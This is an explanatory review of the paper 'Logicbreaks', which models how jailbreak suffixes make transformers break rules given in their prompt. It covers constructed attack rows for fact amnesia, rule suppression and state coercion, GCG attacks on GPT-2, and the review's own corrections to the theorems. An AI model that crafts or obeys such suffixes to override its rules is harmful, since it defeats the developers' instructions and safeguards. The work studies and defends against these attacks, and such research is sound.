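# Logicbreaks: a logical model of how prompts make language models break rules

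## The question the paper asks and the logic it uses

*Logicbreaks* (Xue, Khare and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for studying how added text can make a language model break rules in its prompt. The framework treats rule-following as inference in a simple logic, which gives an exact definition of breaking a rule. The paper uses this definition to study how transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, break rules.

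Developers steer language models largely through written instructions. Before the user's first message, the model receives a system prompt, in which the product's developer specifies which questions to answer, which to refuse and what tone to take. These instructions are prompt-specified rules, meaning that they appear in the text given to the model, whereas other rules come from training. One harmless example from the paper's experiments is to answer any question about sweet potatoes with "I only know about regular potatoes".

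A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model do what its rules or training forbid. Some jailbreaks are plain English, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore its instructions. Others come from automated search, using algorithms such as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG searches for an adversarial suffix, a string that causes a chosen failure when an attacker appends it to the prompt. The strings it finds often look like gibberish.

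By 2024, Eric Wong, one of the paper's authors, had already helped build a defence that inserts tiny typos into the user's request. According to the ASSET Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, it cut the success rate of certain kinds of jailbreak from 80% to under 1%. But this defence works from outside the model, so it doesn't explain what the original prompt did inside it. Many researchers described jailbreaks as rule-breaking, yet Xue and colleagues found no solid theory of when and how such attacks succeed.

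*Logicbreaks* is by Anton Xue, Avishree Khare, Rajeev Alur, Surbhi Goel and Eric Wong, all listed in the paper as members of the University of Pennsylvania's Department of Computer and Information Science (CIS). Xue and Khare contributed equally. Penn CIS lists both as doctoral students of Alur, with Wong as Xue's co-adviser. The first version was posted on the preprint server arXiv on 21 June 2024 and the fifth on 28 February 2025. Between those dates, the team took the work to at least two workshops at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference. One was on scientific methods for understanding neural networks, and the other was the *3rd Workshop on New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning (AdvML-Frontiers)*, which Wong co-organised. The full paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

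The paper is connected to the ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safety, Explainability and Trustworthiness) mainly through its senior authors. Alur has directed the Center since its founding in 2022, and the Center lists Wong and Goel among its researchers. The two students have a weaker link. Xue's CV (2024) lists a 2023 Amazon Web Services grant to the university's ASSET fund, but neither student is on the Center's list of alumni. The paper is work by people at the Center rather than an official Center product. It gives only the department as its affiliation, and it acknowledges the US health research agency ARPA-H, the National Science Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and OpenAI.

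### Tokens, attention and softmax

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with an embedding, a list of d numbers. A prompt of N tokens becomes a table with N rows and d columns. The model uses this table to compute the next token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

A transformer consists of layers that rewrite the table, and attention is the part of a layer in which one row can draw on others. For the row under revision the layer computes a vector called the query. For every row it may draw on, it computes a key and a value. Multiplying the query and a key entry by entry and adding up the products gives a score z, and a function called softmax turns the N scores into attention weights:

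wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The weights are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The layer uses them to compute a weighted average of the values, then adds the result to the row. A small feedforward network then transforms every row separately. In a language model, a row can use information only from itself and earlier rows.

Two features of softmax matter for the later mathematics. First, the weights sum to 1, so giving more attention to one part of the text leaves less for the rest. Second, when a few scores tie for highest and the others are much lower, softmax splits the weight almost evenly among the tied scores. Scores of 0, 0 and −5, for example, give weights of about 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. Xue and colleagues bound the departure from an exactly even split by N·exp(−g), where N is the number of scores and g is the gap between the highest score and the next lower one. For three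 scores, the bound is about 0.02 when the gap is 5 and about 0.0001 when it is 10.

### Recipes as rules

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. In propositional Horn logic, every rule has the form "if P and Q, then R". A rule can have any number of propositions before the "then", including none if it states a plain fact, but it can't use "for all" or "there exists". Many instructions fit this form. The authors' plain-language explanation of the paper on the DebugML blog puts a safety rule in roughly this way: if the user is not an administrator and asks about a forbidden subject, then the model should reject the query.

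The paper's running example comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players craft items out of other items. A prompt lists four recipes and two starting items, a sheep and a log, and asks what the player can make. Let A stand for "I have Sheep", B for Wool, C for String, D for Log, E for Stick and F for Fishing Rod. Having an item and being able to create it count as the same thing. The recipes become a set of rules, written Γ, and the starting items a set of known facts, written Φ:

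Γ = {A → B, B → C, D → E, C ∧ E → F}, Φ = {A, D}

The sign ∧ means "and", so the last rule says that string and stick together make a fishing rod.

Forward chaining is the standard way to find everything that follows. It applies every applicable rule to the known facts, again and again, until nothing new appears. The set of propositions held true at a given step is the proof state, and here it grows like this:

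{A, D} → {A, B, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E} → {A, B, C, D, E, F}

The first step produces wool from the sheep and a stick from the log. It can't produce string, because there was no wool when the step began. The second step produces string from the wool, and the third produces the rod, which requires both string and a stick. A fourth step adds nothing new, so the procedure stops.

For use in a neural network, Xue and colleagues write each proof state as a row of zeros and ones, one place per proposition. {A, D} becomes 100100. A rule becomes a pair (α, β), with α marking its conditions and β its conclusion, so that C ∧ E → F is (001010, 000001). One step of forward chaining from a state s is then

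Apply[Γ](s) = s ∨ ⋁ {β : (α, β) ∈ Γ, α ⊆ s}

where ∨ is "or", taken place by place, and α ⊆ s means that every condition of the rule is already in the state. For the starting facts, two rules qualify, with conclusions 010000 and 000010. Combining these with 100100 gives 110110, which is {A, B, D, E} as before.

The formula applies all applicable rules at once, so their order doesn't matter. Forward chaining repeats this step until the state stops changing, and it derives every proposition that the rules and facts entail. Each step except the last adds at least one proposition, so with n propositions the state can grow at most n times. The task is equivalent to HORN-SAT, a well-known problem that computers can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the input. An ordinary program can therefore compute the right answer for any such prompt, which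 can then be compared with a language model's answer.

### Three properties and three failures

Xue and colleagues consider models that predict one proof state after another. Such a model behaves correctly if its sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, starting from s₀ = Φ, matches the sequence from forward chaining. To subvert the model is to make the two sequences differ. They can differ in many ways, which the paper sorts with three properties. A sequence is

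- *monotone* if sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁ at every step, so that no known fact is lost;
- *maximal* if, at every step and for every rule (α, β), α ⊆ sₜ implies β ⊆ sₜ₊₁, so that every applicable rule is applied;
- *sound* if every proposition in sₜ₊₁ was already in sₜ or is the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were all in sₜ, so that nothing enters without a reason.

After the first step of the crafting example, the state is {A, B, D, E} and the correct next state is {A, B, C, D, E}. If the model moves to {B, C, D, E} instead, it has applied every rule and added no unsupported facts, but it has lost the sheep. This is fact amnesia, a violation of monotonicity. The lapse does little harm here because the wool already exists and the model can still derive the fishing rod. But in the sequence {A, D} → {A, B, E} → {A, B, C}, the model forgets the log and then the stick, after which no rule can restore the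 stick or produce the rod.

Now suppose the model stays at {A, B, D, E}. It has kept every earlier fact and added no unsupported ones, but it has not applied the rule B → C, even though B holds. This is rule suppression, a violation of maximality. If it lasts, the player gets neither the string nor the fishing rod, which requires string.

State coercion violates soundness because the reasoner ends up in a state that does not follow. A mild case is a first step from {A, D} to {A, B, D, E, F}, where the wool and the stick follow but the fishing rod does not. If every later step is correct, the rod stays in the state because a monotone sequence never drops anything.

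Each of these examples breaks exactly one property, but failures can overlap. The paper's illustration of state coercion jumps from {A, D} to {F}, which loses both starting facts, ignores two applicable rules and adds an item without grounds. Its illustration of rule suppression targets D → E after the stick is already known, so the stick disappears, which also breaks monotonicity. The failures are even harder to tell apart in written answers. DebugML illustrates fact amnesia with an answer that skips the derivation of wool, but by the formal definition that is a rule left unapplied, because wool was not yet a known fact.

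What the three properties do provide is complete coverage. The paper's Theorem 2.3 states that a sequence starting from Φ is monotone, maximal and sound if and only if it is the one that forward chaining produces. The proof is short. One direction can be read off the formula: Apply[Γ](s) keeps all of s, adds the conclusion of every applicable rule, and adds nothing else. For the other direction, take any sequence with the three properties and look at a single step. By soundness, everything in sₜ₊₁ comes from sₜ or from an applicable rule, so

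sₜ₊₁ ⊆ Apply[Γ](sₜ).

By monotonicity sₜ₊₁ contains all of sₜ, and by maximality it contains the conclusion of every applicable rule. Those are the only ingredients of Apply[Γ](sₜ), so

Apply[Γ](sₜ) ⊆ sₜ₊₁.

Two sets that contain each other are equal. Both sequences start from Φ, so they agree at every step.

It follows that every departure from the rules violates at least one of the three properties. Within this logic, an attacker can therefore make the model deviate only by causing fact amnesia, rule suppression or state coercion. The theorem also shows how to diagnose a failure from the first state that differs from forward chaining. If that state contains an extra fact, soundness failed. If it lacks a fact that was known before, monotonicity failed. If it lacks a fact that an applicable rule should have added, maximality failed.

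The standard is strict because it judges every step as well as the final answer. A player who makes the wool first and leaves the stick for later ends up with the same six items, but the sequence of states violates maximality at the first step. The test is fair for a model built to apply all its rules at once, like the one-layer transformer in the next section, but too strict for a chatbot that lists its items one sentence at a time.

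### What the logic leaves out

Propositional Horn logic has no quantifiers, so it cannot directly express "for all" or "there exists". A rule about every customer of a shop must be written as a separate rule for each customer, which works only if the list of customers is finite and known. With quantifiers, forward chaining may also never stop. Given the fact that 0 is a number and the rule "for every number there is a next one", it would keep producing new facts forever. Xue and colleagues name more expressive logics as a subject for future work.

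The conditions also can't contain negation. The blog's safety rule has to treat "the user is not an administrator" as a separate proposition, because a reasoner can't infer it from the absence of "the user is an administrator". The logic takes its starting facts as given, so whether a question is about sweet potatoes is settled before any rule is applied. A jailbreak that disguises the subject of a request, so that the model never recognises it, would change those facts without changing any of the rules.

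The restriction that matters most in practice is that the paper considers only rules given in the prompt. It excludes rules that a model learns in safety training, when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous question without a system prompt is acting on these learned rules. The prompt has no line stating them that could become a pair (α, β), so the definitions above don't cover a jailbreak aimed at them.

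## A one-layer transformer that follows rules, and why it can be misled

When the rules appear in the prompt, a transformer with one layer and one attention head (a single set of queries, keys and values) can follow them without error. Xue and colleagues prove this by setting the weights of such a transformer, their theoretical reasoner, by hand. Because they know every weight, they can also work out exactly which added rows make it fail.

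The paper states the result informally as Theorem 3.1 and proves it in the appendix as Theorem B.6. For any maximum length N_max above 2, there is a reasoner with embedding dimension 2n, where n is the number of propositions. Its proof states match forward chaining for every set of rules Γ and known facts Φ, as long as the number of rules plus the number of steps stays below N_max. The weights encode a general procedure for applying rules. They depend on n and N_max but not on the rules themselves, which come from the prompt.

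### One row per rule

Each rule takes up one row of the input, with its conditions α in the first n places and its conclusion β in the other n. A proof state s is also a row, (0, s), with n zeros in front. It has the form of a rule without conditions. The crafting example has six propositions, so its input is a table of five rows and twelve columns:

| Row | α | β | Score at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
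| Sheep → Wool | 100000 | 010000 | 0 |
| Wool → String | 010000 | 001000 | −λ |
| Log → Stick | 000100 | 000010 | 0 |
| String and Stick → Fishing Rod | 001010 | 000001 | −2λ |
| Known facts | 000000 | 100100 | 0 |

The reasoner computes the next state at the last row, appends it to the table as a new row, and runs again. Logicbreaks compares this to chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps and then uses them as input.

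### How one layer applies every rule at once

The scores in the table come from a test of whether a rule applies. For vectors of zeros and ones, (s − 1)·α is 0 exactly when α ⊆ s. Subtracting 1 from every entry of s turns known propositions into 0 and unknown ones into −1. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, so the result is minus the number of the rule's conditions still missing.

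Attention can compute whether a rule applies. The query weights copy s from the last row, and a fixed bias subtracts 1 from each entry. The key weights copy α from each row and multiply it by a large number λ. A row's score is then λ(s − 1)·α, which is 0 if the rule applies and −λ or lower if it does not. The fishing rod rule has two missing conditions at the start, so its row scores −2λ. A row without conditions always scores 0.

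If m rows apply, softmax gives each of them a weight of about 1/m and the others almost nothing. The value weights keep only β and multiply it by another number, μ. Since the layer also adds the old row to the result, the second half of the last row becomes

s + (μ/m) · (sum of β over the applicable rows) + a small error.

The error comes from the small weight left on rules that do not apply. For N rows, the error is at most on the order of μN²·exp(−λ), so it quickly becomes negligible as λ increases.

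These totals are not yet zeros and ones. The feedforward network clamps them, turning anything up to 1/3 into 0 and anything from 2/3 upwards into 1, with a straight ramp in between. One way to do this uses four ReLU units for each number, where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise:

x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3·ReLU(x − 2/3)

The first three terms cancel out, and the last two form the ramp. Four units for each of the d = 2n places give the width of 4d in Theorem 3.1.

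In this example, μ = 10 and λ is large enough that the error can be ignored. At the first step, the sheep rule, the log rule and the known facts apply. Each of these three rows has weight 1/3 and contributes 10/3 times its β. Wool and stick reach 10/3, while sheep and log reach 13/3 because they were already in the state. String and fishing rod stay at 0. Clamping gives 110110, which is {A, B, D, E}, as in forward chaining. At the second step, five of the six rows apply, and string gets 10/5 = 2. At the third step, all seven rows apply, and the fishing rod gets 10/7, or about 1.43, which is still well above 2/3.

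### A sum in place of an OR

Forward chaining combines conclusions with a logical OR, so once one applicable rule makes a proposition true, no other rule can make it false. The reasoner instead adds numbers and clamps the result, which matches OR as long as every entry is 0 or 1. A negative entry can break this match, since adding −1 to 1 gives 0 and turns a true proposition false.

The attacks in Theorem 3.3 all exploit this. The attacker appends an adversarial suffix of two rows to the input. The second row repeats the known facts, (0, Φ), because the reasoner takes its current state from the last row and the attack has to start from the true facts. The row before it depends on the failure the attacker is after:

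- *fact amnesia* uses (0, −κδ), where δ is a non-empty set of known facts;
- *rule suppression* uses (α, −β), where (α, β) is the targeted rule;
- *state coercion* uses (0, κ(2s* − 1)), where s* is the state the attacker has chosen.

The number κ must be positive and large enough. In the last formula, 2s* − 1 has a 1 for every proposition in the target state and a −1 for every other proposition.

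In the crafting example, the attacked input has seven rows, and five of them apply at the first step: the sheep rule, the log rule, the attack row and two copies of the facts. Each now has weight 1/5 and contributes 2 times its β. Without the attack row's contribution, sheep and log would stand at 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, wool and stick at 2, and string and fishing rod at 0. The attack row then changes the totals as follows, again with μ = 10:

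| Attack | A (Sheep) | B (Wool) | C (String) | D (Log) | E (Stick) | F (Rod) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress D → E | 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | {A, B, D} |
| Forget A, κ = 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 | {B, D, E} |
| Coerce to {F}, κ = 3 | −1 | −4 | −6 | −1 | −4 | 6 | {F} |

In rule suppression, the log rule adds 2 to the stick's value and the attack row subtracts 2. The other items are unaffected, so the attack violates only maximality. Theorem 3.3 covers only the first step, but the effect lasts here because the log rule and the attack row always apply together and cancel. The reasoner therefore ends at {A, B, C, D}, with string but no stick and no fishing rod.

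The cancellation is exact, so if a second applicable recipe also produced a stick, the total for E would be positive and the stick would appear. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the targeted rule, but the one printed in the appendix cannot be right. Theorem B.9 requires that α ⊆ Φ and that β contain something outside Apply[Γ](Φ). No rule can meet both requirements, because if α ⊆ Φ, the rule applies and Apply[Γ](Φ) contains all of β by definition.

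Xue and colleagues probably meant that β must contain something outside the known facts Φ, which is how the main text of their first version, from June 2024, states the condition. Even this is too weak if another applicable rule has the same conclusion. It is enough for β to contain something that neither the known facts nor any other applicable rule supplies. Another fix is to replace −β with −κβ. Theorem B.9 refers to a "sufficiently large" κ, but its suffix contains none. With κ restored, the attack row would outweigh any number of competing rules.

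Fact amnesia already has this adjustable strength. The total for the sheep is 5 − 2κ, which must be at most 1/3, so κ must be at least 7/3. In general the threshold is c + 2m/(3μ), where c is the number of applicable rows that assert the fact and m is the total number of applicable rows. The wool still appears, because the sheep is in the current state when the layer tests the rules. Several weaker rows can have the same effect as one strong row. Three copies of the attack row with κ = 1 bring the sheep's total to 1 + (10/7)(2 − 3), or about −0.43. Using several weaker rows matters in the experiments on trained models, where layer normalization shrinks large values.

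State coercion pushes every proposition towards its value in s*, whatever the rules imply. According to Theorem 3.3, it violates soundness for any s* other than the correct next state, but this claim is too broad. If the attacker chooses {A, B, D}, the reasoner moves to that state and misses the stick, but everything in the state is properly justified, so the attack violates maximality instead. The empty state is also sound because it contains nothing. Soundness fails only if s* includes something that forward chaining would not derive at that step, as {F} does. Xue (2025) restates the theorem in a doctoral dissertation, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, dropping the impossible condition on rule suppression but keeping the overly broad one on state coercion. The error mainly affects which property is said to fail, since any wrong state violates at least one of the three.

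### Drawing attention away from a rule

Cancellation leaves the model attending to the targeted rule but subtracts the rule's conclusion. An attacker could also draw attention away from the rule by adding a row with a much higher score. Xue and colleagues added Theorem 3.4 about this method because the suffixes they found by optimisation against trained reasoners appeared to use it.

The theorem concerns the matrix QKᵀ, which combines the query and key weights and determines the scores. It has 2n rows and 2n columns, and the authors divide it into four n × n blocks, M_aa, M_ab, M_ba and M_bb. The letter a stands for the first half of a row and b for the second. Let γ = (α, β) be the targeted rule and z = (0, s) a state with at least one true proposition. If M_ab is non-singular, meaning that it has an inverse, then there is an attack row γ_atk = (α_atk, −β) such that

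γ_atkᵀ QKᵀ z > γᵀ QKᵀ z.

The proof takes two lines. Because the first half of z is zero, the inequality reduces to

α_atk·M_ab s − β·M_bb s > α·M_ab s + β·M_bb s.

When M_ab is invertible, the attacker can choose α_atk to make the attack row's score, α_atk·M_ab s, as large as necessary. A single α_atk works for every state s if it makes that score equal the rule's score, α·M_ab s, plus c times the number of true propositions in s, for a large enough c. If the attack row's score exceeds the rule's by g, the rule's softmax weight is below exp(−g).

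Logicbreaks calls the assumption mild. A low-rank matrix has no inverse, but training usually produces matrices that are only approximately low-rank, and those do have one. However, inverting a nearly singular matrix can require very large entries in α_atk, and the theorem sets no limit on their size.

The theorem also doesn't match the paper's own definition of attention. The last row supplies the query and the rule supplies the key, so the score is zᵀQKᵀγ, plus a term from the bias. In that product, M_ba links the state to the rule's conditions. The printed version swaps the last row and the rule, and so makes its assumption about M_ab. Yet the appendix shows that M_ab can take any values without changing the theoretical reasoner's output. Replacing M_ab with M_ba repairs the argument, and the proof then works as before if the bias is left out.

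With the bias included, attention suppression also works on the theoretical reasoner, as long as some proposition is still unknown. Xue and colleagues used it for rule suppression in the main text of their first version. The attack row was (α − κ(1 − α), 0), which has −κ for every proposition that is not a condition of the rule. When it targets the log rule in the crafting example, this row scores 4κλ at the first step, because each of the four unknown items contributes κλ. Every other row scores 0 or less, so the attack row takes nearly all the attention weight. The sheep rule therefore loses its weight along with the log rule, and the reasoner stays at {A, D}. The later suffix, (α, −β), removes the stick without affecting the wool.

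The two mechanisms both lower the attention weight on a suppressed rule, so they are hard to tell apart from attention weights alone. Under pure cancellation, the log rule's weight still falls modestly, from 1/3 to 1/5, because two more rows apply.

### Negative vectors and long inputs

Fact amnesia and rule suppression depend on negative entries. If the attacker can add only rows of zeros and ones, and the input stays within its maximum length, every contribution is zero or positive. No known fact can then disappear, and every applicable rule still gets its conclusion above 2/3. A row such as (000000, 000001) can still add a fishing rod to the state, which violates soundness relative to the original rules and facts. That row translates to the false statement "I have Fishing Rod". The row that makes the reasoner forget the sheep cannot be translated this way, because Horn logic has no way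 to retract a fact.

Users of a real language model type tokens and cannot insert arbitrary vectors, so whether the proofs apply to such a model depends on whether some token or string of tokens has the effect of a negative entry. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that they assume that one does. They say that their attacks operate in the embedding space, where the parts relevant to reasoning may be close to binary, and that tokens "may exist that play the role of negative values". In the first version, they argued instead that models may not use all of their embedding space when they reason, which would leave room for such tokens.

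Both replies are plausible. Embeddings in real models do contain negative numbers, but an attack needs a token that is negative in the direction that represents, say, having a sheep. Evidence that a model stores propositions in a nearly binary form would support the encoding of facts and rules, but it would not show that such a token exists. The proofs also start from a table with one row per rule, whereas a real prompt spreads each rule over many tokens.

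The limit on length means that repeating known facts can make the reasoner fail. Each of the m applicable rows contributes μ/m, so each contributes less as more rows apply. With μ = 10, a newly derived item is sure to reach 2/3 only if at most 15 rows apply. With 30, a single row contributes only 1/3, which the feedforward network turns into 0. Adding 27 copies of the known facts to the original crafting input raises the number of applicable rows from three to 30. The reasoner then derives neither wool nor a stick, although every added row is true and contains no negative number. A larger μ allows more rows before this failure occurs, but for any fixed weights there is an input long enough to cause it.

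## Experiments on small trained models, GPT-2 and Llama

Xue and colleagues also tested whether trained models fail in the same ways as their theoretical reasoner, first with one-layer transformers, then with GPT-2 and two Llama chat models. The language models are now old. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Llama 3 in 2024.

### One-layer models trained on random rules

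The learned reasoners use GPT-2's architecture, reduced to one layer and one attention head. Like the theoretical reasoner, they have no positional encoding, which normally marks each token's position in the text. They keep GPT-2's layer normalization, which rescales every row to a standard size, while the theoretical reasoner has none.

Each training example has one known fact, A, and 32 rules over n propositions. Six of the rules form a chain. Three derive B, C and D from A alone, one derives E from B and C, one derives F from C and D, and one derives G from E and F.

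The correct states are therefore {A}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, D, E, F} and {A, B, C, D, E, F, G}. The letters stand for different propositions in each example. The other 26 rules are random, except that each also requires an eighth proposition, H. Nothing in the chain produces H, so these rules never apply.

A predicted state counts as correct only if all n propositions are right. Models with an embedding dimension of 2n or more were highly accurate over all three steps, but accuracy began to fall at smaller sizes. The size given in Theorem 3.1 is therefore also enough in practice. Smaller models may have good weights that training did not find, so the result does not show that the bound is tight, although Xue and colleagues conclude that it is.

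It is also unclear what the accurate models learned. In the chain, both conditions of a conjunction always become true at the same step, as B and C do at the first, so a model that applied B ∧ C → E as soon as either condition held would make no mistakes there. The 26 idle rules discourage this shortcut, because some of their other conditions may hold while H does not. But Xue and colleagues describe no tests on chains of a different shape, and acknowledge that they have not shown the models learned correct reasoning strategies.

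### The theory's suffixes on trained models

The next experiment applied the suffixes from Theorem 3.3 to these learned reasoners. A fact amnesia attack had to make the reasoner drop A after the first step. A rule suppression attack had to stop it from applying C ∧ D → F, so that F was missing from the second state and G from the third. A state coercion attack had to make it reach a randomly chosen state. An attack succeeded only if all three predicted states matched the intended ones.

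The attacks failed at first. Xue and colleagues attribute this to layer normalization, which shrinks the large number κ in the attack row. Rescaling makes a row with κ = 100 almost identical to one with κ = 10. This explanation fits fact amnesia better than rule suppression, whose suffix (α, −β) contains no κ in the conference version.

The remedy was to repeat the attack row. This gave fact amnesia and rule suppression high success rates over 16,384 samples. Adding more copies did not always help, and DebugML describes diminishing returns. Part of the reason is that an attack counted as a success only if it produced the exact failure the attacker wanted. When Xue and colleagues counted any departure from the correct states, the rate mostly rose with the number of copies.

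State coercion failed even with repeated suffixes. Xue and colleagues tried 1,024 suffixes on 512 inputs each and found that the outputs for different inputs became more alike as they added copies of the suffix. The suffix seems to override the input without steering the reasoner to the chosen state. The correct next state varies with the input, so most of these similar outputs are presumably wrong, which means the attack still breaks the rules but not in a way the attacker controls.

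### Suffixes found by optimisation

Xue and colleagues also searched for suffixes without using the theorem's formulas. They chose a sequence of wrong states and optimised two added rows until the reasoner's output came as close to it as possible. The attack success rates were high:

| Propositions (n) | Fact amnesia | Rule suppression | State coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
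| 48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

So state coercion is possible against learned reasoners, although not with the theorem's own suffix. Xue and colleagues also argue, from one measurement for each attack, that the optimised suffixes work in the way the theory describes.

For fact amnesia, Xue and colleagues compared the suffix entries for the targeted facts with the other entries. The targeted entries had an average magnitude of 0.63 to 0.91, against 0.08 to 0.13 for the rest. This fits the theory, which puts all the weight on the targeted facts. But the theory also requires those entries to be negative, and the magnitudes don't show whether they are. The first version of the paper gave 0.01 to 0.04 for the targeted entries, although its caption said they were larger than the others. The conference version gives the new figures without explaining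 the change.

For state coercion, the suffix entries had an average magnitude of 1.45 to 3.89, compared with 0.05 to 0.18 for the original input. Most of this gap comes from the zeros in the input. The way Xue and colleagues generate rules makes about 5% of the input entries ones when n = 64 and about 18% when n = 16, which matches the averages they report. It is fairer to compare the suffix entries with 1, the size of an entry that marks a true proposition. They are about 1.5 to 4 times that size, rather than 11 to 78 times the input average.

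For rule suppression, the attention weight on the targeted rule fell from between 0.25 and 0.29 to between 0.13 and 0.18. Xue and colleagues conclude that the optimised suffixes draw attention away from the rule, the mechanism behind Theorem 3.4. However, as with the log rule in the crafting example, adding any two rows that compete for attention lowers the weight. If a rule has weight w and both new rows get the same score as the rule, its weight falls to

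w / (1 + 2w).

For the unattacked weights in the experiment, this gives 0.17 to 0.18. Two of the four measured values match that almost exactly, and the other two are somewhat lower, at 0.13 and 0.16. The cancelling suffix (α, −β) also produces equal scores in the theoretical reasoner, so the drop is weak evidence for attention suppression over simple cancellation.

### GPT-2 and the Minecraft recipes

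The experiments on GPT-2 use ordinary text. Xue and colleagues collected Minecraft recipes from GitHub and generated prompts that list some recipes and starting items, like the sheep-and-log example. They made three datasets, each with 65,536 training prompts and 16,384 test prompts, and trained a separate copy of GPT-2 on each. Crafting everything takes at most one step in the first dataset, three in the second and five in the third. The models answer in sentences such as "I have Sheep, and so I can create Wool", and all three were more than 85% accurate.

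Xue and colleagues attacked these models with GCG, which repeatedly changes the tokens of a suffix to make a chosen opening of the answer more likely. They measured success in two ways. Under the strict measure, an attack that suppresses the rule from wool to string succeeds only if the answer leaves out the string and the fishing rod but still includes the wool and the stick. The laxer measure requires only that the targeted steps are missing, even if the rest of the answer is nonsense.

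| Maximum steps | Fact amnesia, strict | Fact amnesia, lax | Rule suppression, strict | Rule suppression, lax | State coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 0.29 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.0 |

There is no fact amnesia result for one step because the attack targets an intermediate item, and a one-step recipe has none. In the other cases, the two measures differ widely. Among the answers that left out the targeted step, between 30% and 62% also failed the strict test in some other way. GCG can therefore disrupt the crafting task fairly often, but it produces the exact failures the logic defines in less than a third of attempts. Some of the omissions may not depend on the suffix's content, because the models made mistakes before any attack and Xue and colleagues report no comparison with a harmless suffix of the same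 length.

State coercion got a perfect score, but on an easier test than the other two attacks. Each coercion suffix had to work on only one prompt, and Xue and colleagues tried again after a failure. For fact amnesia and rule suppression, one suffix had to work on five prompts. The scores therefore don't show that coercion is inherently easier. The coercion test was also narrower than the theorem, in which the attacker chooses the entire next state. The target was always the same false sentence, "I have String, and so I can create Gray Dye", and the attack succeeded if the answer began with it.

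### Item names in the suffixes

Xue and colleagues found that successful suffixes often contained words from the names of the targeted items. For the false sentence about dye, these words are "string", "gray" and "dye". On average, the suffixes contained 66% to 67% of the relevant tokens for fact amnesia and 53% to 57% for state coercion. Xue and colleagues consider this significant because a random search of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary would be unlikely to find so many of the relevant tokens.

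But according to the appendix, the search could use only tokens that occur in the Minecraft data, where item names are common. GCG also selects tokens that make the target sentence more likely, and language models tend to repeat words they have just seen. A suffix containing "gray" and "dye" should therefore help produce a sentence about gray dye, whether or not the model represents proof states as the theory describes.

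The link to the theory is especially weak for fact amnesia. The theoretical suffix has a large negative value for the fact to be forgotten, but Xue and colleagues compare the presence of a word to a large positive value. By that comparison, the word "wool" should help keep wool in the proof state. A simpler explanation is that the search was optimizing for an answer such as "I have Wool, and so I can create String", which contains the word.

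To test whether the item names matter, Xue and colleagues replaced them in the suffixes with the word "and". The success rate for fact amnesia was then 0.25 on the three-step dataset and 0.22 on the five-step dataset, and the rate for state coercion was between 0.02 and 0.10. They do not state the denominator. These rates probably cover only attacks that had succeeded before the replacement, because 0.25 and 0.22 are higher than the original success rates of 0.14 and 0.21. If so, the replacement disabled about three quarters of the successful fact amnesia attacks and at least 90% of the successful state coercion attacks.

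The replaced words clearly contributed to the attacks, but it is less clear whether they mattered because they were item names, since changing any part of an optimised suffix may ruin it. Xue and colleagues don't report a comparison test that replaced the same number of other words.

### Attention to the suppressed rule

For rule suppression, Xue and colleagues compared attention to the targeted rule with and without the suffix, using 100 successful attacks. The weight fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of layer and dataset and stayed the same in the other. The drop was largest in the middle layers:

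| Layer | One step | Three steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.06 → 0.04 | 0.14 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.95 → 0.30 | 1.00 → 0.29 | 0.88 → 0.08 |
| 7 | 0.91 → 0.25 | 0.91 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.07 |
| 8 | 0.95 → 0.32 | 0.95 → 0.18 | 0.97 → 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.57 → 0.28 | 0.61 → 0.31 | 0.36 → 0.17 |

These drops are much larger than those in the one-layer models, and they match the prediction that a suppressed rule receives less attention. But they are hard to interpret because of how Xue and colleagues measured attention. Each number is a maximum over all the heads in a layer, all the tokens of the rule and up to 256 steps of text generation, so it reflects only the moment when the model attended most strongly to the rule.

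Without an attack, that moment probably comes when the model writes the sentence based on the rule, such as "I have Wool, and so I can create String". A successful attack removes this sentence by definition, so the peak in attention would disappear too, whatever made the model skip the step. The lower attention could therefore be an effect of the suppression rather than its cause.

This objection is based on how the measurement was designed, and no experiment in the paper settles it. One could compare attention just before the model would normally write the missing sentence, or include attacks that failed. A more direct test would raise the attention weights and check whether the sentence returns. *Logicbreaks* does not include this test, though *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) later built on its theory to study the effects of boosting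 attention to instructions.

### Looking for proof states inside GPT-2

Xue and colleagues used linear probes to test whether GPT-2 contains anything like the theory's proof states. A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal vectors. Each probe used the last token's 768-number vector at one layer to predict which items the player could craft. There were 48 probes, one for each combination of the 12 layers and four item-set sizes (32, 64, 128 and 256).

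The probes were more accurate in deeper layers and less accurate when there were more items to predict. When the model was attacked, they tended to recover the state the attacker wanted instead of the correct one. This fits the idea that an attack suffix changes the model's internal proof state.

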